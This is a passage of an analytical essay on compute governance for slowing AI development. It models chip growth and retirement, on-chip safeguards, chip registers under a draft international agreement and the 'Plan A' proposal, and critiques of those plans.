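The values are multiples of effective capacity at the start of the halt. In the second row with δ = 0.3, effective capacity rises for about 18 months, peaks at 1.5 times its starting level and falls below that level after a little over four years. With δ = 0.1, it keeps rising for six years. Forecasters therefore need a good estimate of service life if they expect software to slow down, but can almost ignore retirements if they expect it to keep tripling.

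The "tenth of the old rate" row is probably too pessimistic for the first few years, since a halt would leave researchers with the chips they already had. A large discovery could also make any of these averages inaccurate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2. Another gain of that size would offset almost 20 years of retirements at δ = 0.1, or six to seven years at δ = 0.3.

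People who want to slow AI down disagree about which input to hold back. In Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) from 2030 to 2040. They let computing capacity grow but try to suppress progress in algorithms. One commenter preferred "Plan A*", which would heavily restrict the supply of computing power and thereby slow progress in algorithms too. The commenter thought this might cause a delay of 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. That seems possible only if software progress depends heavily on hardware, because in the top row of the table effective capacity grows at least 11-fold in three years.

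OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 were much milder halts. In August, for example, the company said it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It kept its chips, and the rest of the world went on buying more. In the baseline, the world's stock grows by about 4% in two weeks, so a developer that keeps receiving its share of new chips ends such a pause with more hardware.

### A safeguard that only new chips have

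If every new chip carries a safeguard from now on and the stock is growing steadily, the share of the stock without it after t years is

share of older chips = e^(−(g + δ) × t)

The table compares rapid growth with slow growth.

| With δ = 0.1 | g = 1.10 | g = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older chips fall to 10% of the stock | 1.9 years | 7.7 years |
| Older chips still running at that point | 83% | 46% |
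| Nine in ten older chips have retired | 23 years | 23 years |

Under rapid growth, coverage reaches 90% in less than two years, while most of the older chips are still running. If the 32 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026 were the older chips, about 26 million of them would still be running. That might be acceptable for a safeguard against accidents, but not for one against people who can buy older chips to avoid it.

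23 years is probably too long. Under the seven-year Weibull curve suggested earlier, less than 0.1% of a batch survives for fifteen years. After ten years, though, plenty of chips would remain for an actor who needs only a few hundred.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a possible design for such a safeguard. Every high-performance data-centre AI chip would contain a security module that checks whether the chip's software is valid and up to date. The module could also require a licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, and would block any chip without one. Others could then verify certain facts about a chip's work, such as how much computation a training run had used, without seeing the user's data.

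Many chips already have parts of this system, but commercial versions usually aren't built to resist a skilled attacker with physical access. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the same estimate and adds four more years for wide deployment, but it takes both figures from earlier CNAS work, so it isn't independent evidence about the timetable.

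Four years looks longer than necessary for deployment when growth is rapid. In the baseline, coverage would pass 99% by then, although at g = 0.2 it would reach only 70%. The years of development are a bigger problem, because every chip sold during them lacks the safeguard. If baseline growth continued, the stock would be five times its present size after 18 months and about 80 times after four years. Starting deployment a year later delays 90% coverage by only a year, but it triples the number of chips that will never have the safeguard.

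Ansari compares 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones an international treaty would need most are the least developed. For example, nobody has a working prototype of a secure meter that counts a chip's operations. In one design, 10,000 security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, would take up under 1% of an H100's area. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat.

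*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, finding that countries could probably verify many agreements without speculative new technology, and some with existing hardware. Both conclusions can be right, because an agreement can rely on inspectors and records where on-chip monitoring isn't possible.

Software updates could extend some protection to older chips. CNAS suggests starting with updates that could add an early form of licence to chips for export. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because owners could decline the update and a national government could probably defeat it. They think engineers could retrofit existing chips with better protection in one to two years if authorities already knew where the chips were.

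If engineers retrofitted half of the remaining older chips each year, nine tenths of the older chips would be upgraded or gone in 2.9 years, instead of the 23 years it would take through retirements alone.

### Finding the chips already in service

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that old chips are worth tracking even if new chips soon far outnumber them, because risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and put every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and continue using them for permitted work.

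Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of these clusters, listing the location, type and number of chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. The country would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken and retired chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. The register would also give forecasters direct records of chip retirements, which they now lack.

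The draft's timetable starts with the largest clusters.

| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | When authorities should have found it | Time it would need to reach 10²⁴ operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The deadlines nearly match the time a cluster of each listed size would need to break the limit, so a hidden cluster would have little or no time to finish a banned run. The timetable is also hard to reconcile with the 120 days in the agreement's text, because the smallest clusters may take two years to find. Most chips would still be monitored early, since most are in large data centres.

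A register that missed 1% of the 32 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026 would leave out 320,000, enough to reach the limit in under an hour if someone could connect them all. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

Software progress would also weaken the size limit. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a limit that starts at 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues therefore reluctantly want to restrict AI research as well as chips. They warn that ordinary computers would otherwise eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring those would be unacceptable even if it were possible.

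Plan A also begins with the chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and move them all into data centres that each side can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Eventually, either government could stop any chip in these data centres from running. Until the technology for this was ready, they would rely on cruder switches.

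The same article gives Plan A's estimate that someone without AI chips would need 5–10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, matching that model three years later would take only 0.2–0.4% of them. The estimate is reassuring for now, but it will remain so only if software progress slows, which the size limit also depends on.

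### Objections to a register

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a LessWrong critique of *AI 2040: Plan A*, points out that monitoring the chips that run AI would let government officials read almost everything people do with it. The plan allows some private use, in which companies would not store users' requests, but limits the version with the strongest privacy to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Astral Codex Ten replies that the rules for chips resemble US rules for addictive medicines, which burden factories and pharmacies without creating a surveillance state. The comparison works well for a register of hardware, but it doesn't answer the worry about reading people's requests, because an inspector can count chips without seeing what they do.

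The critique also argues that the plan gives the two governments no way to settle disagreements except for one side to shut down the other's chips. It adds that China probably would not feel the need to sign, since the US lead in AI may be only about eight months. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present race, and that whichever country is behind will have more reason to want one.

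Political support might not last as long as the chips do. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises the concern that the deal depends on both countries staying convinced of the danger while presidents and public opinion change. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that the team behind the plan gives it only a 3–15% chance of happening. The team also estimates about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were constant, it would be about 6% a year, and the agreement would have a 27% chance of lasting twenty years intact.

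If the agreement collapsed, the amount of hardware left would depend on what it had limited. If it had restricted training but let the installed base grow at g = 0.2, its former members would have 7.4 times as much hardware after ten years as at the start. If it had stopped all purchases and δ were 0.1, they would have 37% of what they started with. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaving chips in service would allow a country to break the agreement quickly, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take a decade or more. They accept this risk so that people can keep using the AI they already have.
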